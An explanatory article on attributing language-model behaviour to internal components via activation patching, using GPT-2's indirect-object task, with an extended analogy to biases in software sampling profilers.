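# Sampling-based attribution of model behaviour to internal mechanisms

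## What is attributed, and what can be sampled

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic steps whose parameters are learned from data, so no programmer has written down how it works. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside such networks. One of its central tasks is attribution, which means finding out which internal parts cause a given behaviour and how much each part contributes. Researchers usually do this by intervention. They change the value that one part computes, run the rest of the network with that change, and measure how much the output changes.

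A researcher can do this for every part of a small network on a few inputs. The computation required grows quickly for larger networks, because each intervention needs its own run. AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B processes a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Researchers therefore measure a sample of the possible interventions or use gradients to approximate their effects. Either way, the result is an estimate, and judging it requires knowing exactly which quantity it estimates.

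### From tokens to logits

Most attribution research on language models studies transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probability that each token comes next.

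In between, the network holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. The layers have no other channel between them. In the form that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, the residual stream after *L* layers is

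$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the output of the attention module in layer *k* and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP block.

An attention module runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs. A head moves information between token positions. At each position, it forms a query vector and compares it with the key vector at every position up to the current one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors from those positions using these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is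 a neuron. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits.

The final vector is a sum of one term for each head and MLP block, but these terms don't capture a head's full effect. A head in layer 3 also changes what every later layer receives, and those layers respond nonlinearly. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer and before the unembedding, is another nonlinearity, although for one fixed input it comes close to multiplication by a single number. As a result, a head's direct contribution to the sum usually differs from the change in the output when a researcher removes the head.

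### The running example

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple rule for solving it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

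A *component* is any part of the network to which a researcher attributes an effect, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a connection between two of these. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network, and finer divisions require more computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 2,016 head-and-position pairs on this 14-token prompt.

The *behaviour metric* is the number used to measure the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since most of the remainder goes to words that are neither name. A head that raised both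 names' logits equally would change the probability but not the logit difference, so which components count as causes depends partly on the metric.

Attribution also needs something to compare with. The *clean input* is the prompt on which the behaviour occurs. The *counterfactual input*, which many papers call the corrupted input, is a matched prompt, changed so that the behaviour disappears or comes out differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to alter an IOI sentence and the property that each one traces. Applied to Mary and John, four of them look like this:

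| Counterfactual prompt | Difference from the clean prompt | What a comparison can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave … | The recipient is now John, the name in second place | Components that carry the recipient's name or its place |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave … | The recipient is now John, still in first place | Components that carry the name but not the place |
| When Mary and John …, Alice gave … | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
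| When Alice and Bob …, Charlie gave … | All names are new and none repeats | All components relevant to the task |

Components that respond only to what both prompts in a pair share, such as being in English, go undetected whichever row one picks. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated random names, as in the last row.

### One pair, and the average over many

*Activation patching* measures the effect of one component on one pair. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the activation of component *n*, that is, the value it computes. She runs the clean input and notes the metric. Then she runs the clean input again, overwrites the activation of *n* with the stored value, lets everything downstream recompute, and notes the metric once more. The *patching effect* is the metric with *n* patched minus the metric without. Kramár and colleagues' definition, in slightly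 lighter notation, is

$$I(n; x, x') = m(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')) - m(x)$$

where *x* is the clean input, *x′* the counterfactual input and *m* the metric. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence and 2.3 with one head patched. The effect is −1.2, and the head supports the right answer. A positive effect would mean that it works against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues did find heads of that kind.

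Researchers seldom care about one sentence only. They usually report the average over a distribution *D* of pairs:

$$I(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim D}\,[\,I(n; x, x')\,]$$

For IOI, *D* might cover every sentence that Wang and colleagues' 15 templates can produce with different names, places and objects. The *target quantity*, or estimand, is the number that an estimator would return with unlimited samples and no approximation error. The average effect over *D* is a different target quantity from the effect on a single pair. If patching a head lowers the metric by 2.0 on half the sentences and doesn't change it on the rest, the average effect is −1.0, but the effect on each sentence is either −2.0 or 0.

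Spread of this size is normal in real models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and they conclude that a component's effect is better treated as a random variable than as a fixed property. Part of the spread is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced IOI separately for each prompt that the model got right, and the traces clustered by prompt format. An average over mixed formats can therefore combine several mechanisms into one score.

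Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged. If a head has an effect of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half, the absolute value of the average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 1. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of the average, but when they estimate it from gradients, they take absolute values before averaging so that opposite effects do not cancel. Both conventions are valid, but a reader comparing two papers has to know which one each used. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result, under either convention, holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

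Many studies move beyond single components to identify a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that the researchers say carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its *faithfulness*, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. *Ablation* removes a component's information by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input.

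### What a researcher can draw at random

*Exact tracing* means computing every component's contribution for a given input, by intervention or by arithmetic, without sampling or approximation. The result is exact only for the chosen intervention and metric. *Sampled attribution* estimates the contributions from a random or selected subset of the possible measurements. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network given a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produces the same activations and output scores. Any chance variation therefore comes from what the researcher samples, and there are four things to sample.

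**Inputs.** The researcher picks, say, 200 pairs from *D* and averages their effects. This is the most common kind of sampling, though papers often don't present it as sampling.

**Replacement activations.** A clean sentence can be paired with many counterfactual sentences, since the names "Alice, Bob, Charlie" work as well as any other three. Each counterfactual supplies a different value to patch in, which changes the measured effect. Averaging over counterfactuals of one type is harmless, but changing the type changes the quantity being estimated. Méloux and colleagues built counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings, and the set of components identified as important changed as they increased the noise.

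**Sets of components.** The effects of single components do not add up to the effect of a group. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with counterfactual values, and the logit difference fell by 3.68 on average. It fell by more when they replaced only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Learning how components combine therefore requires patching groups of them, but 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups, so the groups have to be sampled. Such samples are used to estimate the Shapley value, which is a component's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added. The way groups are drawn also affects which claim is tested. Asiaee notes that when a random mask marks each unit for replacement with probability *p*, setting *p* = 0.1 tests a claim about mild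 disturbances, while *p* = 0.5 tests one about much more severe disturbances.

**The model's own outputs.** A language model in use normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. If the behaviour is the final answer after a page of written reasoning, the metric is a probability that the researcher has to estimate from repeated runs. *Thought Anchors* (2025) generated 100 continuations from each sentence of a reasoning text. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares the distribution of final answers when a sentence is kept with the distribution when it is replaced by one with a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart they are. Both papers study pieces of text, not internal components, but a researcher who patches an attention head and measures the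 effect on long answers has to sample in the same way.

A single study can sample from several of these at once. Gradient methods can estimate effects without sampling. The best known, *attribution patching*, multiplies each activation difference by the gradient of the metric, which estimates the effects of all components on one pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. Unlike exact tracing and sampling, it replaces each measurement with a linear approximation. Researchers usually then average these approximations over a sample of inputs, which introduces sampling error.

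### Three ways to be wrong

In an invented example, a head's patching effect averages −0.60 over all IOI sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between sentences. A researcher who measures the effect exactly on each of 9 random sentences will typically miss the average by about 0.10, since the typical error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sentences. With 900 sentences, it is 0.01. This kind of error, called *variance*, shrinks as samples are added. One way to estimate its size is the *bootstrap*, which redraws the dataset with replacement many times, repeats the analysis on each redraw, and measures how much the result varies.

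Suppose the researcher now uses a gradient approximation that gives −0.35 on average for this head. Her estimate scatters around −0.35 on 9 sentences and is almost exactly −0.35 on 900, which is still 0.25 away from the true value. This error is *bias*, and adding samples does not remove it. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal this bias, because every resample uses the same approximation and the results agree with one another. To detect it, she would have to patch the head exactly on at least some of the sentences.

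An estimate can also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity for the question. Suppose a developer wants to know why the model named the wrong person in one sentence. The head's average effect is −0.60, measured without error, but its effect on that sentence is 0.00. More samples or a better approximation of the average would not help the developer explain that mistake.

That mismatch is easy to spot. A subtler one comes from the direction of the patch. One can put a counterfactual activation into the clean run and see what breaks (noising), or put a clean activation into the counterfactual run and see what recovers (denoising). Imagine two heads, A and B, either of which is enough to lift the metric from 0 to 4. If the researcher breaks A in the clean run, B still does the job, the metric stays at 4, and the effect is 0. If she restores A in the counterfactual run, the metric rises from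 0 to 4. Both measurements are exact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two directions differ by an interaction term,

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{broken}} + Y_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

where each *Y* is the metric in one of the four runs. Here it comes to 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, enough to hide A completely from anyone who only tries breaking it.

The gap can also be large in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching to rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI in both directions. When the counterfactual sentence only swapped the two names, the two rankings correlated at 0.919. With three new names the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. A study that reports "the important heads" without stating the patching direction and the type of counterfactual therefore does not define the quantity it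 estimates.

Changing how sentences are sampled during a study can also change the quantity being estimated. Suppose a head has an effect of −0.2 on 90% of sentences and −1.0 on the other 10%, for an average of −0.28. If a researcher notices the strong cases and draws half of her sample from them, her unweighted average will converge to −0.60. Asiaee describes this problem for evaluations designed to find failures, and corrects it by giving less weight to measurements that the search oversamples.

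### The order of work

An attribution study has to start by defining its target quantity, which means choosing the components, the metric, the distribution of pairs, the replacement values and the direction of patching. The researcher then measures effects exactly where this is practical, either by patching one component at a time or by splitting the model's output into its additive terms. Where it isn't, she samples sets of components or uses gradients, and reserves exact measurement for checking the leading candidates. She also has to decide how many prompts and outputs to sample. Testing whether the identified components are causes is worthwhile only if the estimates prove reliable. Software engineers met many of the same problems earlier with profilers, which interrupt a running program at intervals to estimate where it spends its time. The biases of these tools are the simplest examples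 of how a sample can mislead.

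## What sampling profilers for software get wrong, and why

A profiler measures how much of a program's running time each part takes. Developers use one to decide which code to rewrite when a program is too slow. The parts are usually functions, which Java programmers call methods, and a method is "hot" if it takes a large share of the time.

### Recording every call, or interrupting at intervals

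An instrumenting or tracing profiler adds a small piece of code, called a probe, to each function. The probes count the calls and can time them, so the tool misses nothing, however brief. But the probes also slow the program down. *Exploring the Use of Learning Algorithms for Efficient Performance Profiling* (Palkar, Suri and colleagues) reports that a script that parses web pages took almost 50% longer under cProfile, Python's built-in tracer. *Towards realistic results for instrumentation-based profilers for JIT-compiled systems* (Burchell, Larose and Marr, 2024) reports that even the instrumenting profiler with the lowest overhead increased the run time of Java programs 82-fold.

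A sampling profiler interrupts the program at intervals, often every 10 milliseconds, and records which function is running. It usually also records the call stack, the chain of calls that led to that function. The profiler estimates each function's share of the running time from its share of the samples. Sampling adds little overhead. *Don't Trust Your Profiler* (Burchell, Larose and colleagues, 2023) measured average slowdowns of 1% to 5.4% for six Java sampling profilers. The documentation of Python's *profiling* package recommends sampling for most work, and tracing for anyone who needs exact call counts or must catch functions that finish between two samples.

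The statistics look reassuring. If a method really takes 20% of the time and the profiler collects 3,000 independent samples, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{3000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The formula assumes that the profiler is equally likely to catch the program at any moment, that it credits each sample to the right function, and that the program runs as it would have run without the profiler. Each of these assumptions can fail.

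### Safepoint bias

A Java program runs inside a virtual machine, which periodically frees memory the program no longer needs. The virtual machine can do this safely only when the program's data are in a consistent state, so the compiler inserts safepoints, also called yield points, where the program can pause. Many Java profilers read the call stack only at these points, so when a sample is due, they have to wait until the program reaches the next one.

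Safepoints slow programs down, so compilers remove those they can do without. Pendleton (2010), in *Improving accuracy of Java profilers*, quotes an explanation by Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues that a compiler may leave safepoints out of a loop if it can establish that the loop allocates no memory and will not run indefinitely. Tight numerical loops meet both conditions and also tend to be hot.

Suppose a program repeats a 100 ms cycle. Method A runs for 90 ms and contains no safepoint, then method B runs for 10 ms and contains one. Nine out of ten sample requests arrive while A is running, but the program continues until it reaches the safepoint in B, so the profiler finds B on the stack. A request that arrives after the safepoint waits until the next cycle's safepoint, which is also in B. The profiler therefore attributes 100% of the time to B, which ran for only 10% of it.

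More samples only make the wrong answer look more certain. If none of *n* independent samples falls in A, the usual 95% upper limit on A's share is about 3/*n*. That limit falls from 3% after 100 samples to 0.03% after 10,000, even though A's true share is 90%. A developer who trusts the profile and deletes B entirely saves 10 ms per cycle, whereas halving A's time would have saved 45 ms.

The result also depends on where the safepoint is. If the compiler moves it from B to the end of A, every sample goes to A instead.

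Palkar and colleagues found a profiling error in Python that more samples did not fix, although safepoints were not the cause. The sampling profiler statprof reported the wrong function as the main bottleneck in their script. They confirmed the mistake by timing the function directly, and by removing the call and measuring the time saved. Raising the sampling rate tenfold slowed the program by 30% without improving the profile. They suspect that statprof undercounts functions called inside a loop.

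Newer Java profilers can read the stack between safepoints. Async-profiler and Honest Profiler use an internal function of the virtual machine to do this, and Java Flight Recorder uses its own code. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, as Burchell and colleagues explain. By default, the virtual machine keeps the information that links machine code to source code only at safepoints, so a profiler may still have to use a nearby safepoint to work out which method it has interrupted.

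### Timing, skid and inlining

Regular sampling can synchronise with a program that repeats itself. Suppose a program has a 10 ms cycle, with 7 ms in method C and 3 ms in method D, and a profiler interrupts it exactly every 10 ms. If the first sample lands in D, every other sample will too, and D will appear to take 100% of the time. Starting the profiler a few milliseconds later could give C 100% instead. Random intervals solve this problem, but they would not help with A and B above, because the program would still run on to the safepoint after every request. Mytkowicz and colleagues therefore proposed a profiler that waits a random time between samples and also reads the stack outside safepoints.

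Skid is a similar delay on a much smaller scale. A processor takes a moment to stop, and by then it may have reached a later instruction, so the profiler assigns the sample to that one. Modern processors also execute instructions out of order, which makes it even harder to tell which instruction took the time. A slow read from memory can appear to take no time, while the quick addition after it appears slow. Skid matters most when someone is studying single instructions. Burchell and Marr (2025), in *Divining Profiler Accuracy*, assume that such errors are acceptably small when they add up the time over a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish.

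Inlining causes larger errors. To avoid the overhead of a call, a compiler often copies the body of a small method into the method that calls it. The small method then has no separate machine code there, so the profiler needs the compiler's records to match each instruction to its original method. Java's just-in-time (JIT) compiler does this inlining while the program runs.

On Queens, a small benchmark that places queens on a chessboard, four of the profilers that Burchell and colleagues tested attributed roughly 8% to 15% of the run time to the method placeQueen. JProfiler attributed 68% to 82% to it, and perf, a general Linux tool, about 90%. The paper's working hypothesis is that perf and JProfiler ignore inlining. This fits the results from async-profiler, which divided about 98% of the time between placeQueen and two helper methods that it calls. A profiler that counts the helpers'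 inlined code as part of placeQueen should report a figure close to perf's. If the hypothesis is right, perf's figure is a fair measure of the time spent in placeQueen's compiled code, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to know which source code to improve.

### The profiler changes the program

Attaching a profiler alters timings and memory layout, which can lead a JIT compiler to optimise the program differently. Some of Burchell and colleagues' benchmarks ran faster with a profiler attached. In a post about Java profilers, Manson (2010) reports, crediting Mytkowicz and his co-author Amer Diwan, that the position of the safepoints can also depend on which profiler is running. Two profilers may therefore give different results because each has caused the compiler to produce a slightly different program.

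Instrumentation has the same problem in a stronger form, so recording every call does not guarantee a correct profile. Probes change which optimisations the compiler applies, so they count reliably but in a program that no longer behaves like the original. Burchell and colleagues (2024) therefore call instrumentation precise but not necessarily accurate. The instrumented profiles in their paper did not even show whether inlining was switched on. Python's tracer causes a milder distortion because it slows functions written in Python but not those written in C, which makes the C functions look relatively faster than they are.

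### Disagreement between profilers

Pendleton, a software developer, describes spending years improving code that Java profilers had marked as hot, with no visible gain. Other changes, which should have made no difference according to the profilers' results, brought large gains. In 2010, Mytkowicz and colleagues published an explanation. They ran four widely used Java profilers on the same programs and found that the profilers often identified different methods as the hottest. When two profilers' results differ in this way, at least one must be wrong. All four profilers took samples only at yield points.

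Disagreement between profilers does not show which one is wrong, so the team also devised a test with a known answer. They inserted a computation of Fibonacci numbers into a chosen method as the program loaded. A correct profiler should then report more time for that method, by about the amount the computation takes. The profiler in the invented example would fail this test, because it would still report 0% for A after 20 ms of extra work raised A's true share from 90% to 92%. The commonly used profilers often failed the real test too, while the team's own prototype, which sampled at random times, gave much better profiles.

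Thirteen years later, Burchell and colleagues repeated the comparison with six profilers, some designed to avoid safepoint bias. They chose conditions that favoured the tools, using 14 small, single-threaded benchmarks that do exactly the same work every time. They ran each benchmark 30 times with each profiler. Each run had 300 iterations of about 100 ms and produced roughly 3,000 samples.

| Profiler | Largest difference between runs in one method's share (percentage points) | Most methods ranked hottest on a single benchmark over 30 runs |
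|---|---|---|
| async-profiler | 18 | 6 |
| Honest Profiler | 18 | 9 |
| Java Flight Recorder | 29 | 10 |
| JProfiler | 26 | 2 |
| perf | 99 | 4 |
| YourKit | 32 | 2 |

Random sampling error explains only a small part of this. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the highest and lowest of 30 estimates should typically lie about 3 points apart. The median difference was between 2 and 8 points, depending on the profiler, so for some tools the differences on most methods were close to what sampling error would produce. Differences of 18 points or more need another cause. The worst case was the DeltaBlue benchmark, on which Java Flight Recorder ranked ten different methods as hottest at least once. A developer could not have seen this variation in a single profile.

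Some of the variation may be real. On Queens, the share that async-profiler gave to the hottest method ranged from 57% to 72%, and the runs fell into two groups with slightly different run times. The compiler may have made a different choice in each group, in which case the profiler measured both correctly. Burchell and Marr later argued more generally that every run of a system that is not fully deterministic has its own correct profile.

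The six profilers agreed on the hottest method for only three of the 14 benchmarks. On DeltaBlue and Richards, they reported five different methods between them. Async-profiler, Honest Profiler and Java Flight Recorder agreed with one another on 12 of the 14. These three may be right, but they collect samples in similar ways, so they could also share a mistake.

### Testing profilers against a known slowdown

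Burchell and Marr returned to the idea of planting a known change, but they objected to the Fibonacci test because the JIT compiler optimises the program after the extra code has gone in. The insertion can therefore change decisions such as inlining, making the tested program differ from the original in unplanned ways. So they modified the compiler to add the extra work at almost the last step, after the major optimisations.

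The extra work consists of instructions that copy a processor register to itself, which takes time but changes nothing. In *Evaluating Candidate Instructions for Reliable Program Slowdown at the Compiler Level*, also from 2025, Burchell and Marr tried six kinds of instruction for this purpose and found only two suitable. For each basic block, their system measures the run time with the processor's hardware counters, then adds instructions and measures again until the block is slower by the intended amount. When they aimed to slow whole benchmarks by 50%, 100% and 150%, the median slowdowns were 50.0%, 100.0% and 146.8%.

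They then tested async-profiler, Java Flight Recorder, JProfiler and YourKit in two ways. In one test, they slowed every block by the same factor, which should leave each method's share of the time unchanged. On 13 of the 14 benchmarks, all four profilers reported shares within 5 percentage points of the expected ones. The exception came from missing compiler records, which made it impossible to match the machine code to the right source code.

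A profiler that is wrong in the same way every time also passes this test. In the invented example, B still gets 100% of the samples after the time of both methods doubles. The other test, in which Burchell and Marr slowed only selected blocks, is harder to pass. If a method takes 20% of the time and its own time doubles, its share should rise to 0.4/1.2, or 33%, and the added time should not appear anywhere else. Three of the profilers attributed most of the changes correctly, but JProfiler attributed most of them to the wrong place.

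In the 2023 study, JProfiler was among the most consistent of the six profilers, never producing more than two candidates for the hottest method. The later experiment used a newer version and a different compiler, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a developer who chose the profiler with the most repeatable output could have chosen the least accurate of these four.

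The reference is only approximate, because the hardware counters rely on sampling and are subject to skid. Burchell and Marr also used small deterministic programs on a single type of processor, so their results are weak evidence of how the profilers perform on a large server application.

### Causal profiling

An accurate profile can still mislead a developer about what to change. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) describes a program that runs two functions in parallel and ends when both have finished. Function *a* takes about 6.7 seconds and *b* about 6.4. The conventional profiler gprof attributes 55% of the time to *a* and 45% to *b*. But removing *a* entirely would shorten the runtime by only 4.5%, because *b* would still take 6.4 seconds, and removing *b* would not shorten it at all, because *a* takes longer.

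Coz is a profiler that measures the gain directly. It can't make a line of code faster, so it simulates the speedup by slowing everything else down. Whenever the chosen line runs, Coz pauses all the other threads (the parts of the program that run in parallel) for a set fraction of the time the line takes. At the end, it subtracts the total length of the pauses from the running time. To simulate a 10% speedup of *a*, it pauses *b* for 0.67 seconds in total, so *b* finishes after 7.07 seconds. Subtracting 0.67 gives 6.4 seconds, which is how long the program would take if *a* were 10% faster. The same procedure for *b* delays *a* to 7.34 seconds, and subtracting the 0.64 seconds of pauses gives 6.7, so speeding up *b* produces no gain.

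Coz repeats such experiments while the program runs, choosing the size of the speedup at random and the line from samples of what is running. Half of the experiments use a speedup of zero and serve as the baseline. Coz keeps testing lines that have shown no effect so far, because some lines matter only after the program has finished starting up.

Programs ran 17% slower on average under Coz. Curtsinger and Berger used it to make the database SQLite 25% faster and the caching system Memcached 9% faster, and to speed up six programs from a standard benchmark suite by as much as 68%. Most of these changes involved fewer than ten lines of code. Coz's predictions matched the gain for the whole program in the cases where they could measure how much faster they had made a line. Coz also found lines that would slow the program down if they ran faster, usually because threads were competing for the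 same resource. A conventional profile cannot show this because it reports each function's share of the running time, which is never negative.

### What carries over to neural networks

These studies are about software, so they apply to model attribution only by analogy. The analogy holds best for restricted sampling. A researcher who patches only attention heads may credit a head with information that an earlier MLP block computed and the head passed on, much as the profiler credited B with A's time. Adding prompts does not help, because the researcher is still not measuring the MLP block. Similarly, if a component matters only on sentences that the researcher has excluded, its measured effect stays at zero however large the sample grows.

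Disagreement between attribution methods is informative too, but only if they estimate the same quantity, which noising and denoising do not. Agreement can mislead when two methods share an approximation. The best check is the one that exposed JProfiler's errors, which is to make a change whose correct attribution is known in advance and see whether the method reports it. Researchers can do the same for neural networks by building or training a model with a known mechanism.

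Another difference is that the method times in a single-threaded program add up to the total, so a profiler that attributes too much time to one method must attribute too little to another. Patching effects have no such total, as the IOI heads in GPT-2 small showed. They are more like the results in a causal profile, where *a* contributes 4.5% and *b* contributes nothing, although removing both would save all the time.

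Neural networks are easier to measure than software in one respect, because reading an activation does not disturb the computation the way probes disturb a Java program. Exact tracing may be slow, but researchers can use it as a reference for faster estimates.

Ablating an attention head requires choosing what it means for the head to contribute no information, and each kind of ablation can give a different effect. Coz avoids this choice because it is clear what it means for a line of code to take no time.

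## Measuring one component at a time

An activation patching sweep measures the effect of every component, one at a time. Each measurement is exact for the chosen metric and replacement value, but the results depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the patch.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put clean activations into the counterfactual run. In an example using their clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", the counterfactual prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To find the components that carry the landmark's identity, a researcher stores every activation from the clean run. She then reruns the counterfactual prompt once for each component, restoring only that component's clean activation, and measures how much the metric changes. She repeats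 this on other prompt pairs and averages the effects.

Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, so many papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

Suppose the metric is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −3.0 on the counterfactual prompt, and −1.5 when the researcher restores one head. The score is 1.5/6.0 = 0.25, so restoring the head recovers a quarter of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, but scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

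A component can score high without carrying the answer. If a patch merely disrupts the model so that it favours neither city, the metric rises from −3.0 to 0 and the score is 0.5. The researcher can detect this by checking whether the logit of "Paris" itself went up.

### Choosing the replacement value

| Replacement | What the patch removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including any constant part that later layers rely on | Zero may be far from the component's normal values |
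| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever differs between those prompts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Value computed after adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens | Much of the information in those tokens | The model never met such embeddings in training |
| Value from a counterfactual prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The result depends on the prompt chosen |

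*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how the choice of replacement value can change which connections count as part of a circuit. It examines a tiny transformer with a known mechanism, which computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The model's attention head uses the position of each token, which it receives from the input embedding. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another input preserves this information, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection doesn't count.

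Earlier researchers had scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated counterfactual replacement. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored connection-level versions of the algorithms against the counterfactual-replacement circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched counterfactual prompts in 2023, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment they patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. They corrupted each sentence by either replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or adding noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

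With probability as the metric, each method detected six of the 13 target heads, but not the same six. Using noise detected none of the three name movers, which copy the right name to the output, and one of the two duplicate-token heads, which recognise the repeated name. Using matched prompts detected one name mover and neither duplicate-token head. When Zhang and Nanda altered the first two names instead of the third, almost every variant detected all three name movers.

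Noise also seems to disrupt the mechanism instead of just removing information. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, whereas noise split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, fully recovered the behaviour with matched prompts (a normalised score of 1.04) but reached only 0.49 with noise.

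The choice between noise and matched prompts also affected the evidence for a well-known claim about factual recall. Earlier experiments with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring layers at a time. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. Part of the noise peak came from restoring layers together, which had up to 1.75 times the effect of restoring each layer separately and adding the results.

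Matched prompts gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks, so Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise always exaggerates. They recommend matched prompts where suitable ones exist and noise otherwise.

### Breaking or restoring

When either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one does. The opposite happens when a behaviour needs several components at once. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the mechanism that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document after answering a question. Their clean prompt contained a relevant document, and their counterfactual prompt contained an irrelevant one. The metric was the logit of the bracket that opens a citation minus the logit of a full stop.

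Corrupting a single head in the clean run could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring a single head in the counterfactual run typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as evidence of a mechanism that checks several conditions and cites only if all of them hold. A researcher who used only restoration would have underestimated how much the model depends on that head.

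### Logit difference or probability

Using probability as the metric can hide components that work against the right answer, because probability can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's counterfactual runs with swapped names, the right name from the original prompt had an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that average by at most 0.03, and a negative effect had to reach about −0.027 to count as detected. The metric missed one of the two negative name movers, heads that reduce the right name's logit, because its effect was −0.022.

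With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the average probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads. The logit difference detected both in each case, since logits have no lower limit. But it compares only two tokens, so Van Dort and Heuss, for example, could not tell whether a component made a citation more likely or the full stop less likely.

### Nodes or paths

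Patching a head changes what every later component receives, so the measured effect combines all the routes from the head to the output. Path patching separates these routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it for IOI, and *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running total:

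$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input reaches the output by four paths: directly, through $f_0$ alone, through $f_1$ alone, and through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. To test whether the last path matters, a researcher computes

$$y' = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x')\big)$$

where *x′* is the counterfactual input. Only $f_1$ receives the changed value of $f_0$. If *y′* is close to *y*, then $f_1$ makes little use of what $f_0$ computes.

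Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction, the tendency of language models to continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". The simplest explanation involves two heads. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came before. A later head, the induction head, attends to a position whose preceding token was "N" and copies the token at that position.

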